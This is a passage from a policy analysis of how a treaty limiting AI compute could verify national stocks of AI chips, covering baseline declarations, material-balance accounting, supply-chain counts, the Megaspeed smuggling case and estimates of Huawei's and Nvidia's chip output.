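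The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a cluster's chance of being on the other. That is plausible for clusters that a careless owner forgot, but a ministry that hides a cluster will try to keep it off every list. The lists then overlap more than they should, and the estimate comes out too low. The method is therefore a fair test of how well a government has searched its own country, but it can't reliably show whether the government is lying.

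To detect deliberate omissions, inspectors need records the state doesn't control. For example, a foreign manufacturer may have received a warranty claim or a software update request for a chip whose serial number isn't on the register. If the record dates from shortly before the baseline, the state has to explain what happened to the chip. Such records are the closest equivalent to the North Korean samples. They work less well for smuggled chips, whose owners have reason to avoid the manufacturer, and hardly at all for chips that a state designs and makes at home.

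### Honest mistakes and late declarations

A state may leave chips out because it doesn't know about them. Even nuclear-weapon states have lost track of material they guarded closely. In 1996 the United States published a history of its plutonium stock and reported finding 2.8 tonnes less than its records implied, a gap 350 times the IAEA's significant quantity. Much of the difference probably came from measurement errors and from plutonium stuck in pipes or thrown out with waste. A state could lose track of chips in other ways. Universities, bankrupt start-ups and regional governments may all own some that no ministry has recorded.

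China would find smuggled chips particularly hard to declare. Selling them is not illegal there, according to Epoch, so the government could ask owners to register them without accusing the owners of a crime. But many owners would rather stay silent, because American prosecutors could use the serial numbers to help identify the dealers who supplied the chips, and buyers might lose their source. To get an honest Chinese baseline, the United States might have to promise not to use the declarations in smuggling cases. That would be a considerable concession, because the American government has spent years trying to stop the trade.

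An amnesty could encourage late declarations. States and owners could have six months, for example, to add chips to the register without penalty. South Korea set a partial precedent in 2004, when it told the IAEA about past experiments it had failed to declare. Its scientists had separated 0.7 grams of plutonium and enriched 0.2 grams of uranium. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council. The quantities were tiny, however, and a state that admitted to 50,000 missing chips could not expect the same response.

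If chips declared late push a state over its cap, the state would have to give up chips it could have kept by saying nothing, so forgiving the omission is not enough to encourage disclosure. The parties could let the state place the excess chips in monitored storage, or count them against its future purchases. Either option would leave the state better off than if inspectors had found the chips.

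A state might abuse the amnesty by hiding chips until a rival was about to expose them and then declaring them as an oversight. To prevent this, the amnesty could exclude any site that another party had already identified. The other party could prove that it had done so by publishing a hash of its list of suspected sites before the amnesty began and revealing the list only after the deadline. A state hiding chips would then not know which of its sites the amnesty still covered.

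## Balancing the account against production, trade and scrapping

After the baseline, inspectors can compare each new count of a state's chips with what factories, customs offices and recyclers have recorded since the last one. They use the material balance from nuclear accounting, with terms that suit chips:

unaccounted-for chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified scrapping − closing stock

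A positive result means that chips are missing, and a negative result means that inspectors found more chips than the records show. A surplus can be just as serious as a shortage, because the extra chips may come from an undeclared stock or an unreported production line. Inspectors should balance each chip model separately before converting the counts to H100-equivalents. Otherwise a surplus of 22,700 H100s could hide the loss of 10,000 B200s, because the two groups have about the same total speed.

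### Who keeps the records

| Term | Main records | Who keeps them | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | The previous closing stock, or the baseline | The state and the inspectorate | Earlier inspections |
| Production | Wafer, packaging and test logs | Chipmakers and their contractors | Deliveries of memory and other parts |
| Imports and exports | Customs forms, invoices and shipping documents | Customs offices, sellers and carriers | Records of the country at the other end |
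| Verified scrapping | Serial numbers and certificates of destruction | Owners and recyclers | Inspectors or cameras at the recycling plant |
| Closing stock | Site registers | Data centres and warehouses | Physical counts |

Most states produce no AI chips, so imports are the most important entry in their accounts. Most of the world's AI chips are made in Taiwan, which few governments recognise as a state. The IAEA has nevertheless inspected nuclear material there for decades, under an agreement that also involves the United States. This sets a precedent for inspecting chip factories in Taiwan without settling its status.

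A legal shipment should leave records in two countries, so a forged export is easy to expose if the supposed importer cooperates. But neither government sees the whole route. In 2025, after suppliers' servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, Singapore's home affairs minister said the government had "no visibility beyond our borders", in remarks published by his ministry. The ministry had to ask the United States and Malaysia for documents. That same month, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted his country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025).

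If a buyer lies about where servers are going, the invoice, shipping document and customs form can all match and still be false. In July 2026 the Singapore Police Force (2026) announced fraud charges against four companies and further charges against four people in its server investigation. A fifth person faced 41 charges in November over the purchase of 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). These allegations concern false representations to obtain servers, and the courts have yet to test them.

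Open trade data reveal only a small share of chip smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or around 450 chips at $30,000 each. That is about 0.1% of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved into China in 2024 and 2025.

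### From wafer to server

Production is the hardest term to measure from a single record, but a chip passes through several companies before anyone can use it, and each keeps some kind of count. An H100 begins as a die of 814 square millimetres on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. About 63 dies fit on a wafer. Some have defects, but Nvidia can still use a die with a few defects by switching off the faulty parts, so an H100 uses only 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die. The share of dies that are usable, called the *yield*, is a trade secret.

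Ten thousand wafers carry about 630,000 dies. At a yield of 70 per cent, 441,000 are usable, and at 60 per cent, 378,000. A factory that reported its wafers truthfully but understated its yield by ten percentage points could hide 63,000 usable dies. Inspectors therefore need the factory to keep its rejected dies so that they can test a sample instead of relying on the reported number of rejects.

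Counting the memory is a better check. An H100 needs five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a B200 needs eight. If a plant receives 2.5 million stacks and reports making 480,000 H100s, which use 2.4 million, it must explain the other 100,000, enough for 20,000 more H100s. Some will be in storage and some will have broken during assembly, but the plant can't alter the delivery figures, which come from other companies, often in another country.

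In advanced packaging, a plant mounts the die and the memory on an interposer, a piece of silicon that connects them. The chip could then move from the separate record of loose dies into the main account. Testing follows, and the tester's log should list one passed chip for every chip shipped. A US export rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) requires independent testing in the United States to verify the performance of certain chips bound for China. If all chips underwent such testing, the laboratories could also count them.

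Server makers then usually mount eight H100s on a board, or 72 newer chips in a rack, so the number of boards is another figure to compare.

| Step | What to count | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Making lithography machines | Machines delivered and serviced | ASML alone, for the extreme-ultraviolet machines behind the most advanced chips |
| Logic dies | Wafers, usable dies and rejects | TSMC, with about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips |
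| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | Interposers and finished packages | Mostly TSMC, with contractors such as ASE and Amkor |
| Final testing | Test logs | A few contractors, mainly in Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Boards and racks | Dozens of firms, including Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell and Supermicro |

In 2025 most AI chips were made using versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, probably at only two or three plants. The same plants make phone chips, but an AI chip is easy to recognise by its memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices. Server assembly is far more dispersed, so each chip should be individually registered in the account before it reaches that stage.

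The counts are less independent than they appear in the table. TSMC makes the dies and also packages many of them, so comparing its wafer and packaging figures would expose a clerical error but not deliberate misreporting by the company. Chips from Chinese factories go through a largely separate supply chain, so outsiders have to estimate their number by other means.

### Monitoring the factories

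Under the design in Baker's appendix on chip accounts, instruments on the chipmaking machines, or on their power supply, would record how much the machines produce. Inspectors would compare the readings with the factory's purchases of materials. They would also check the building against its plans, to find hidden rooms or extra production lines, and watch the exits permanently.

American and Soviet inspectors kept such a watch for years under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and another in Utah. They looked for vehicles large enough to hold a missile. Guards at a chip factory would have to search bags as well as lorries, because a standard carrier of 25 wafers weighs less than 10 kilograms and holds nearly 1,600 H100 dies, counting the defective ones.

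Baker would use cameras and satellite positioning to follow shipments after they leave the factory. Sites would also have to hold each chip for a minimum period between receiving and shipping it. Otherwise, a warehouse could always tell inspectors who asked to see a chip that it had just sent the chip elsewhere. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a serious attempt to keep many chips at undeclared sites, and notes that each stage needs a tighter tolerance than the whole system because the errors add up.

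Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, the treaty body would follow new chips from the fabrication of logic and memory, through packaging, testing and assembly, to installation in a monitored data centre. It would also monitor key inputs such as lithography machines. Any factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible.

Members could expect approval to sell chips to one another, but could not sell them to non-members. The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a state with chips long after that state left the treaty. If monitoring proved unworkable, the parties could fall back on a ban on all new AI chips. This would give up any benefits of those chips but simplify the accounting, since inspectors would only have to confirm that a factory was making no AI chips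 and would not need to know its yield.

### Deciding whether a gap means anything

The figures in the following example are invented. A *standard error* is the typical size of the mistake in a figure. The standard error for exports is zero because the example assumes that the importing countries have confirmed every chip.

| Term | H100e | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
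| Plus production | 300,000 | 15,000 |
| Plus imports | 200,000 | 4,000 |
| Minus exports | 50,000 | 0 |
| Minus verified scrapping | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Expected closing stock | 1,410,000 | |
| Closing stock found | 1,385,000 | 6,925 |
| Unaccounted for | 25,000 | about 21,300 |

Added together, the errors come to almost 44,000. But independent errors partly cancel, because some figures will be too high while others are too low, so statisticians add the squares and take the square root:

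√(10,000² + 15,000² + 4,000² + 0² + 8,000² + 6,925²) ≈ 21,300

The gap of 25,000 H100e is only about 1.2 times this combined error. If nothing were missing, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one year in eight. But the gap is also nearly eight times the significant quantity for a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the inspectorate can't use this evidence to accuse the state or to reassure the other parties.

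The inspectorate needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. If the errors are normally distributed, an honest state's measured gap will exceed 1.645 standard errors 5 per cent of the time. An inspectorate that accepts that rate of false alarms would set the threshold at 1.645 × 21,300, or about 35,000 H100-equivalents. A state that was really 35,000 short would trigger the alarm only half the time, since errors are as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger, or about 70,000 in total. That many H100-equivalents could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in five and a half months.

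Smaller losses would usually go undetected. With the alarm threshold at 35,000, a loss of 32,000 has a 44 per cent chance of triggering the alarm, and a loss of 3,200 has a 7 per cent chance, barely more than if the state had taken nothing. Lowering the threshold to 25,000 would catch more cheats, but in an agreement with 20 honest members it would also produce two or three false accusations a year.

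Better measurement helps most where the error is largest. Halving the production error would cut the combined error to about 16,900 and the alarm threshold to about 27,700. Perfect import records would lower the combined error only to 20,900.

### Errors that build up

Inspectors also need to add up the balance over several years to catch slow losses. Each closing stock becomes the next opening stock, so errors in the counts between the first and the last cancel out, but errors in the production, trade and scrapping figures remain. If the example's flows and errors recurred for five years, the combined error would reach about 40,900 H100e and the alarm threshold about 67,300. A state that removed 10,000 H100e every year would be 50,000 short by then and would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of setting off the alarm.

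This arithmetic is valid only if overcounts are as likely as undercounts. *Biased* errors all go in the same direction, so they add up instead of cancelling out. If 100 data centres each miscount by about 100 chips at random, the national total will typically be off by about 1,000. If they all use the same faulty inventory program, which adds 100 chips at every site, the total will be off by 10,000. Over 25 years, if the yearly errors stay the same size, the accumulated error grows to five times the yearly error when the errors are random and 25 times when they are biased.

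Something like this happened at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant, which extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In January 2003 the government disclosed that the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than the fuel should have contained. The shortfall was only about 3 per cent of the total, but it averaged about 8 kilograms a year, which is one significant quantity of plutonium. Officials attributed part of it to radioactive decay and to plutonium lost in liquid waste, and a review later in 2003 reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms. Nobody showed that Japan had diverted any plutonium, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out.

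The expected amount at Tokai came from calculations of what reactors had produced. An assumed yield could mislead chip inspectors in the same way. If they assumed a yield of 70 per cent at a factory that achieved 69, the account would list as missing 6,300 chips that never existed for every 10,000 wafers.

### What serial numbers would change

If every chip had a serial number, inspectors could compare lists of chips instead of totals. They could then identify which chips made up the gap in the example and where each was last known to be, and most of the counting error would disappear.

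But the numbering has to cover each chip from production to scrapping. If it removed the errors in stocks and imports but left those in production and scrapping, the combined error would still be 17,000. Inspectors would have to record each number at the factory and read it again before the chip was destroyed. They should read it electronically from the chip itself, because an owner can move a printed label to a broken chip.

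False records would then be the main danger, and the equation is poor at exposing them. If a factory makes 315,000 chips, reports 300,000 and sends the rest to a secret site, the gap is zero, just as it is when chips are omitted from the baseline. A false certificate for 15,000 scrapped chips or a forged export record also leaves no gap. Each of these lies needs a check from outside the account, such as the memory makers' deliveries, a witness at the recycling plant or the importing country's register.

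### Broken, resold and scrapped chips

Few operators publish how often their chips fail. One of the better public sources is Meta's 2024 paper on training its Llama 3 models. During 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times, and GPU memory faults another 72 times. If every fault had ruined a different chip, Meta would have lost about 1.3 per cent of the chips in that time, or 9 per cent a year. Technicians can often restart or repair a chip, so the permanent loss must have been smaller, but the figures don't show by how much.

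For a stock of a million chips, the difference between annual failure rates of 2 and 9 per cent is 70,000 chips. The equation, like the MIRI draft, therefore subtracts only chips verified as destroyed. Under warranty, a manufacturer may keep a faulty chip and send back another with a different number. The account has to link the two, or it will show one chip lost and one unexplained.

Evidence on service life comes mostly from company accounts. In 2025 Amazon cut the write-off period for some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened the period for its servers to five and a half. These are accounting estimates, and a chip can keep running after its owner has written it off. If chips last five years, a constant stock of a million would lose 200,000 a year, five times the scrapping in the example.

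Retirements are much lower now because the industry has grown so fast. If sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year, sales five years ago were only about 1 per cent of today's. A treaty that stopped this growth would cause retirements to rise relative to sales, and a few years later inspectors would have to witness the destruction of far more chips than anyone scraps now.

A resale within one country doesn't change the national balance, but it moves the chip to an owner who may not have registered. Recyclers may also be tempted to sell working chips instead of crushing them. According to Epoch AI, chips on China's grey market can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Baker proposes having inspectors present while a plant destroys chips and cameras monitoring the plant the rest of the time.

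### Shipments and site records at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, is the best-known case in which import and site records for AI chips disagree. It had imported 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000. If Megaspeed began with no chips and exported or scrapped none, about 50,000 are unaccounted for, or 37 per cent of imports. Epoch AI assumes that most of these were B200s and estimates the missing capacity at about 111,000 H100e, which could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in under four months.

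Random miscounting can't explain a gap of that size, but a difference in timing or coverage might. The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by a data firm, according to a summary of Bloomberg's investigation posted on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. A batch of chips had arrived only in the final month, and others could have been in warehouses when Nvidia's staff visited. Nvidia's own figure was converted from a count of servers and racks.

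An accountant could easily mistake the value of contracts for the value of imports. C4ADS puts Megaspeed's imports from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion, whereas International Business Times (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. An inspector who treated the second figure as imports would count billions of dollars' worth of chips as missing, though they may never have left a factory. A seller's assurance cannot replace import records either. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but trade records show that another $787 million of its hardware arrived afterwards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

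The allegation that Megaspeed diverted chips to China was still unproven in early December 2026. The US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation, and the company has hired an American law firm to take a full inventory of its GPUs, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In late November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American technology. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state in the rule that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

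Singapore's police found insufficient evidence in February that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence. The prime minister said in November that the inquiry into the company itself was continuing, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported hardware on to other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

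Some physical evidence has begun to appear. TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026) reports that filings place servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre tied to Megaspeed's founder. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, then said a server found in Shanghai was one it had shipped to Malaysia. A single server can't account for 50,000 chips, but investigators can use its shipping record to identify which part of the journey to examine. The inventory could help them trace the remaining chips in the same way if the law firm lists every serial number and the manufacturers say where they sent each missing one.

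## Estimating production that the other side cannot see

Gigabyte could say where it had sent the server found in Shanghai because it kept a shipping record. No foreign company keeps such records for a chip that Huawei designs, a Chinese factory makes and a Chinese firm buys. Outsiders have to estimate how many of these chips exist, and their estimates for a single year differ by a factor of four.

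More public information is available about the production of American-designed chips than about Huawei's. TSMC, a listed company in Taiwan, makes most of the American-designed chips, and the firms that sell them publish accounts every quarter. Huawei has no outside shareholders and doesn't publish its output of Ascend chips. Its main manufacturer, SMIC, is listed but doesn't report how many dies it makes for Huawei.

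Some Chinese firms are more open. Cambricon, a smaller listed designer, reported making 127,673 chips and selling 117,436 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Those figures are more exact than the rounded totals that Nvidia's chief executive has given. But Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the computing power that Chinese designers have produced so far. ChinaTalk estimates the total at about 904,000 H100e, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

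### Estimates of Huawei's output

The US Commerce Department gave the lowest estimate for 2025, 200,000 Ascend chips, though Epoch AI suspects that this covers only chips made entirely in China. Among investment banks, Bernstein estimated 700,000 and Mizuho more than 700,000, according to Wccftech. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis, gives the highest detailed estimate, 805,000. Epoch estimates about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100e (90 per cent range 450,000 to 620,000). Epoch relied on SemiAnalysis for much of this because its work was the most detailed, so the two estimates are not independent.

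*China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes 400,000 chips for 2025 in a median scenario and 800,000 in a high one. It attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips to SemiAnalysis, but SemiAnalysis published 805,000. McGuire may have confused two years, since Patel and colleagues forecast 250,000 to 300,000 chips for 2026 if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory.

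Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026, or 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number of chips. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* says that people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg the company plans to make about 600,000 of one model, the 910C, roughly double the 2025 output.

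| Estimate | Ascend chips in 2025 | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | None given |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000 (910C only) | About 600,000 (910C only) |
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | None given |
| Mizuho | More than 700,000 | None given |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese memory alone |
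| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

According to the Hudson Institute, the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. Even if each B300 counts as 3.8 H100s, the ratio of their total processing performance, the top of that range is about 610,000 H100e, well below Epoch's estimate of 880,000.

### Why the estimates differ

The number of wafers is a poor guide to the number of chips. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. A 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and about 80 such dies fit on a wafer. At Mizuho's estimated yield of 30 per cent, SMIC could make enough dies for 6.5 million 910Cs a year, eight times the highest estimate for 2025. But SMIC also makes phone chips, which are smaller and easier to produce, and outsiders don't know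 how it divides its capacity.

Huawei can also change the yield by redesigning the chip. Its newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 per cent of dies the size of a phone chip worked, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. At that defect rate, each wafer would yield about three and a half times as many usable dies for the 950 as for the 910C. An analyst who kept using the old yield would miss most of the increase.

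Nobody outside Huawei knows how many of its chips used SMIC's dies. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected this stockpile to run out by about mid-2026 and thought SMIC could then supply enough dies. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made nearly all the dies in the 910B and 910C. If so, Huawei's past output is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce.

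Analysts mostly agree that HBM now limits production more than dies do. Epoch AI uses a material balance to estimate how much HBM Huawei has left. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or 166 million gigabytes. Ascend chips made in late 2024 and 2025 contain 97 million gigabytes. If 20 per cent of attempts to package a chip fail, making those chips used up 122 million. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. If Huawei got 90 per cent of the stacks, or if only 10 per cent of packaging attempts failed, the remainder would be enough for 410,000.

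Epoch adds 150,000 910Cs to allow for memory smuggled in 2025. It infers the amount of smuggled memory from unusually high revenue at two distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. The full estimate for 2026 has four parts:

| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and earlier smuggling | 430,000 |
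| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The third row depends heavily on timing. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is converting production lines to HBM. Epoch assumes that CXMT reaches each year's forecast capacity only in December and that chips appear five months after their memory wafers enter production. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate by three quarters.

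The evidence also conflicts on whether that memory exists in such quantities. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without saying where it came from. Either Chinese production has grown faster than Downing's reporting indicates, or the memory comes from a source that Epoch's model underweights.

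### What China can see of American production

China can track Nvidia's output fairly closely from the company's quarterly revenue, but Google's and Amazon's chips are harder to count because the two companies design them for their own use. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which has the chips made. It subtracts Broadcom's sales to other customers and divides the rest by an estimated price per chip.

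Uncertainty about price alone leaves a wide range of possible chip counts. Epoch thinks Google pays between $9,800 and $14,700 for a seventh-generation TPU, so $10 billion would buy between 680,000 and 1.02 million of them. The difference is about 780,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch estimates Huawei will make in all of 2026.

Amazon's accounts are even less informative because, as Epoch AI notes, much of its capital spending goes on warehouses for its retail business. Epoch AI based its first estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips partly on satellite images of two data centres, then cut it to 1.4 million after Amazon's announcement. A Chinese analyst using the same public evidence could have made the same mistake. Epoch AI is least confident in its Trainium figures and most confident in its Nvidia figures.

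US government chip purchases are partly public. El Capitan, a supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each about as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers. In principle, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under nine months. China can find El Capitan in public rankings, but it has no comparable source for computers that intelligence agencies buy in secret. A seller may include those chips in its reported revenue without identifying the customer.

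China also has to watch new factories in the United States. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Blackwell chips made in Arizona. If packaging moves there too, some chips will be made and used without ever leaving the United States. Customs records at Taiwanese ports won't include them, so China would need access to the American plants.

Americans face similar difficulties in interpreting official Chinese figures. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that puts the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if they counted 8-bit ones. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s. An official total is hard to compare with other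 estimates unless the government also states the number format and lists the chips.

### Whether China would trust Taiwan's records

American companies have good reasons to report revenue honestly, because lying to investors is a crime and auditors check the accounts. But financial audits don't verify the number of chips produced, which inspectors would need to know to verify a treaty. Chinese officials might also doubt that a company would reveal a secret government order if Washington told it not to. Records would be harder to falsify if they came from several companies in different countries, including the South Korean firms that make most of the memory in American-designed chips. Those firms depend on American technology, though, so China might not regard them as neutral.

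TSMC's records are the most useful for counting American-designed chips, but also the most politically awkward to use, because Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and refuses to deal with its government as a sovereign authority. The IAEA carries out inspections in Taiwan by treating its dealings with the island as non-governmental and listing it as "Taiwan, China" in its documents. A chip inspectorate could use the same wording, and inspectors from countries that neither side distrusts could compare TSMC's production logs with deliveries from its suppliers.

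China would still worry that Taiwan, which relies on American military support, would help the United States conceal chips. The United States also has reason to be cautious. When Huawei obtained its 2.9 million dies, TSMC presumably knew how many it was making, but the order came through another company, so even a production log with the correct count could have misidentified who would end up with the chips.

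### From a percentage to a number of chips

If the estimate of a state's production is uncertain by 30 per cent, the state could have made almost a third more chips than the other side believes. The next table applies this uncertainty to Epoch's estimates for 2026 (880,000 H100e for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia), with output held constant for three years. As in the material balance, an error that repeats every year grows in proportion to the number of years, while random errors grow with the square root of that number.

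| | One year | Three years, random errors | Three years, same error each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 264,000 | 457,000 | 792,000 |
| Nvidia | 6.9 million | 12 million | 20.7 million |

At 50 per cent utilisation, 264,000 H100e could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 44 days. The last column is more realistic for Huawei, because a wrong assumption about yield or memory would affect every year's estimate. The gap would be larger if output grew. McGuire's high scenario for 2025 to 2027 totals about 3.9 million H100e, and 30 per cent of that is nearly 1.2 million.

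The figures for Nvidia overstate China's uncertainty, because outsiders can estimate Nvidia's output more accurately than Huawei's. Even so, a 4 per cent error in the estimate of Nvidia's output is larger than Huawei's entire production. A rule that allowed both countries the same percentage error would therefore favour the United States.

The parties would have to know Huawei's production to within about 3.6 per cent and Nvidia's to within 0.14 per cent to keep possible hidden output below 32,000 H100e a year, which is enough for one run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Outside estimates have no prospect of being that precise for either company.

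### Four ways to reduce the uncertainty

Governments could count chips as they leave the factory, infer maximum output from equipment and materials, exchange production figures, or stop building new production capacity. Each option would require different things from the two sides.

| Measure | What China would reveal | What the United States would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Counting at factory exits | All advanced chip plants, including those Huawei runs through other companies, and what they ship | Shipments by model, including in-house chips, with access to plants in Arizona |
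| Ceilings from equipment and materials | Machines in use or in storage, including home-made ones, and sources of memory | Orders for machines and memory, which indicate future expansion |
| Reciprocal disclosure | Huawei's output by model each quarter | Google's and Amazon's in-house chips, and government purchases |
| Freeze on new capacity | Existing production lines and what each one makes | The same, for American plants and, with their consent, those of allies |

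Counting chips as they leave the factory would improve the estimates most. The best place to count is the packaging plant, where the dies and memory become a usable chip. Counting only HBM would miss Huawei's 950PR, which uses slower memory and makes up half of the company's expected output for 2026. If inspectors counted only finished chips, Huawei could keep its yield secret, but the inspectors would need another way to make sure that good dies didn't leave with the rejects.

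Inspectors would also have to record the chips that were still in production on the first day. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from starting the wafer to finishing the package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At 1.5 million chips a year, dies for about a million chips would be in production at any time.

Counters don't help at undeclared factories. Patel and colleagues describe Huawei building its own plants through a growing network of shell companies. For counters to cover those plants, China would have to name the companies, some of which may hold equipment in breach of export controls. It would also want assurance that the counters didn't record manufacturing secrets. Shih and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese scholars, discuss how the two countries could research verification tools that both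 trust. A factory counter would be a suitable early project because it only has to recognise and count packages.

Estimating a production ceiling from equipment requires less access, because foreign suppliers already know which machines they sold. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) identifies lithography equipment and memory production as China's main bottlenecks. But SMIC's machines could already make the dies for several million chips a year, so a ceiling based on them would be many times actual production. China also stockpiles foreign tools and is learning to copy them, and sales records would miss the copies.

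Memory sets a tighter limit for chips that need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and foreign sales data can help estimate the supply. Epoch AI found that the share of the world's HBM with no known buyer rose to about 38 per cent in late 2024, which fits reports that Chinese firms were stockpiling it. As China makes more of its own HBM, foreign sales data will become less useful.

Reciprocal disclosure would be the quickest to arrange. Cambricon's annual report and Amazon's announcement about Trainium2 suggest that companies can publish unit numbers without serious harm. Publishing them would be a larger change for Huawei, and a false figure could easily go undetected. If Huawei made 1.9 million chips and reported 1.5 million, its report would match the best outside estimate. A false report would still be useful evidence if an inspector later found chips it had left out.

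A freeze on new factories would be easier to observe, because satellites can see a large construction site, but it would not freeze output. SMIC could switch machines from making phone chips to making Ascends, and CXMT could convert ordinary memory lines to HBM. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later. An effective freeze would have to cover what each line makes, and inspectors would have to go inside the factories to check.

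The terms would also be hard for China to accept. Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, and a freeze would preserve that lead. Epoch AI calculates that in an optimistic scenario Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 as Chinese memory production grows. China would give up that growth in return for limits on its rival. The United States would have to persuade its allies to halt investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

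A freeze should also take effect on the day governments announce it. When the United States announced controls on HBM in December 2024, it gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time, according to Patel and colleagues, enough for about 875,000 910C chips.

### Trading export controls for access

Export controls give China good reasons to hide production. If China reveals a shortage of some part, the United States learns where new restrictions would hurt most. Patel and colleagues, for example, identify HBM as the bottleneck and then urge the US government to blacklist CXMT and restrict the tools it needs. Some entries in an honest Chinese declaration, such as the dies from TSMC, would also be evidence of past violations.

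China can't know in advance whether a published figure would help the case for the controls or the case against them, and a high figure can be as awkward as a low one. McGuire uses Huawei's low output to argue that the controls work and should stay. According to The Wire China, an Nvidia report highlighted Huawei's stockpile of chips to argue against the controls, but the researcher Lennart Heim drew the opposite conclusion, asking why Huawei would turn to TSMC if it could make that many itself.

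CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China, as the weaker side, will conceal its manufacturing capacity and yields, hiding its strengths as well as its weaknesses. It suggests that the United States might discover major Chinese advances only one or two years after they happen. This forecast is based on reasoning from China's position, not on Chinese documents. If it is right, China won't give up this secrecy without getting something in return.

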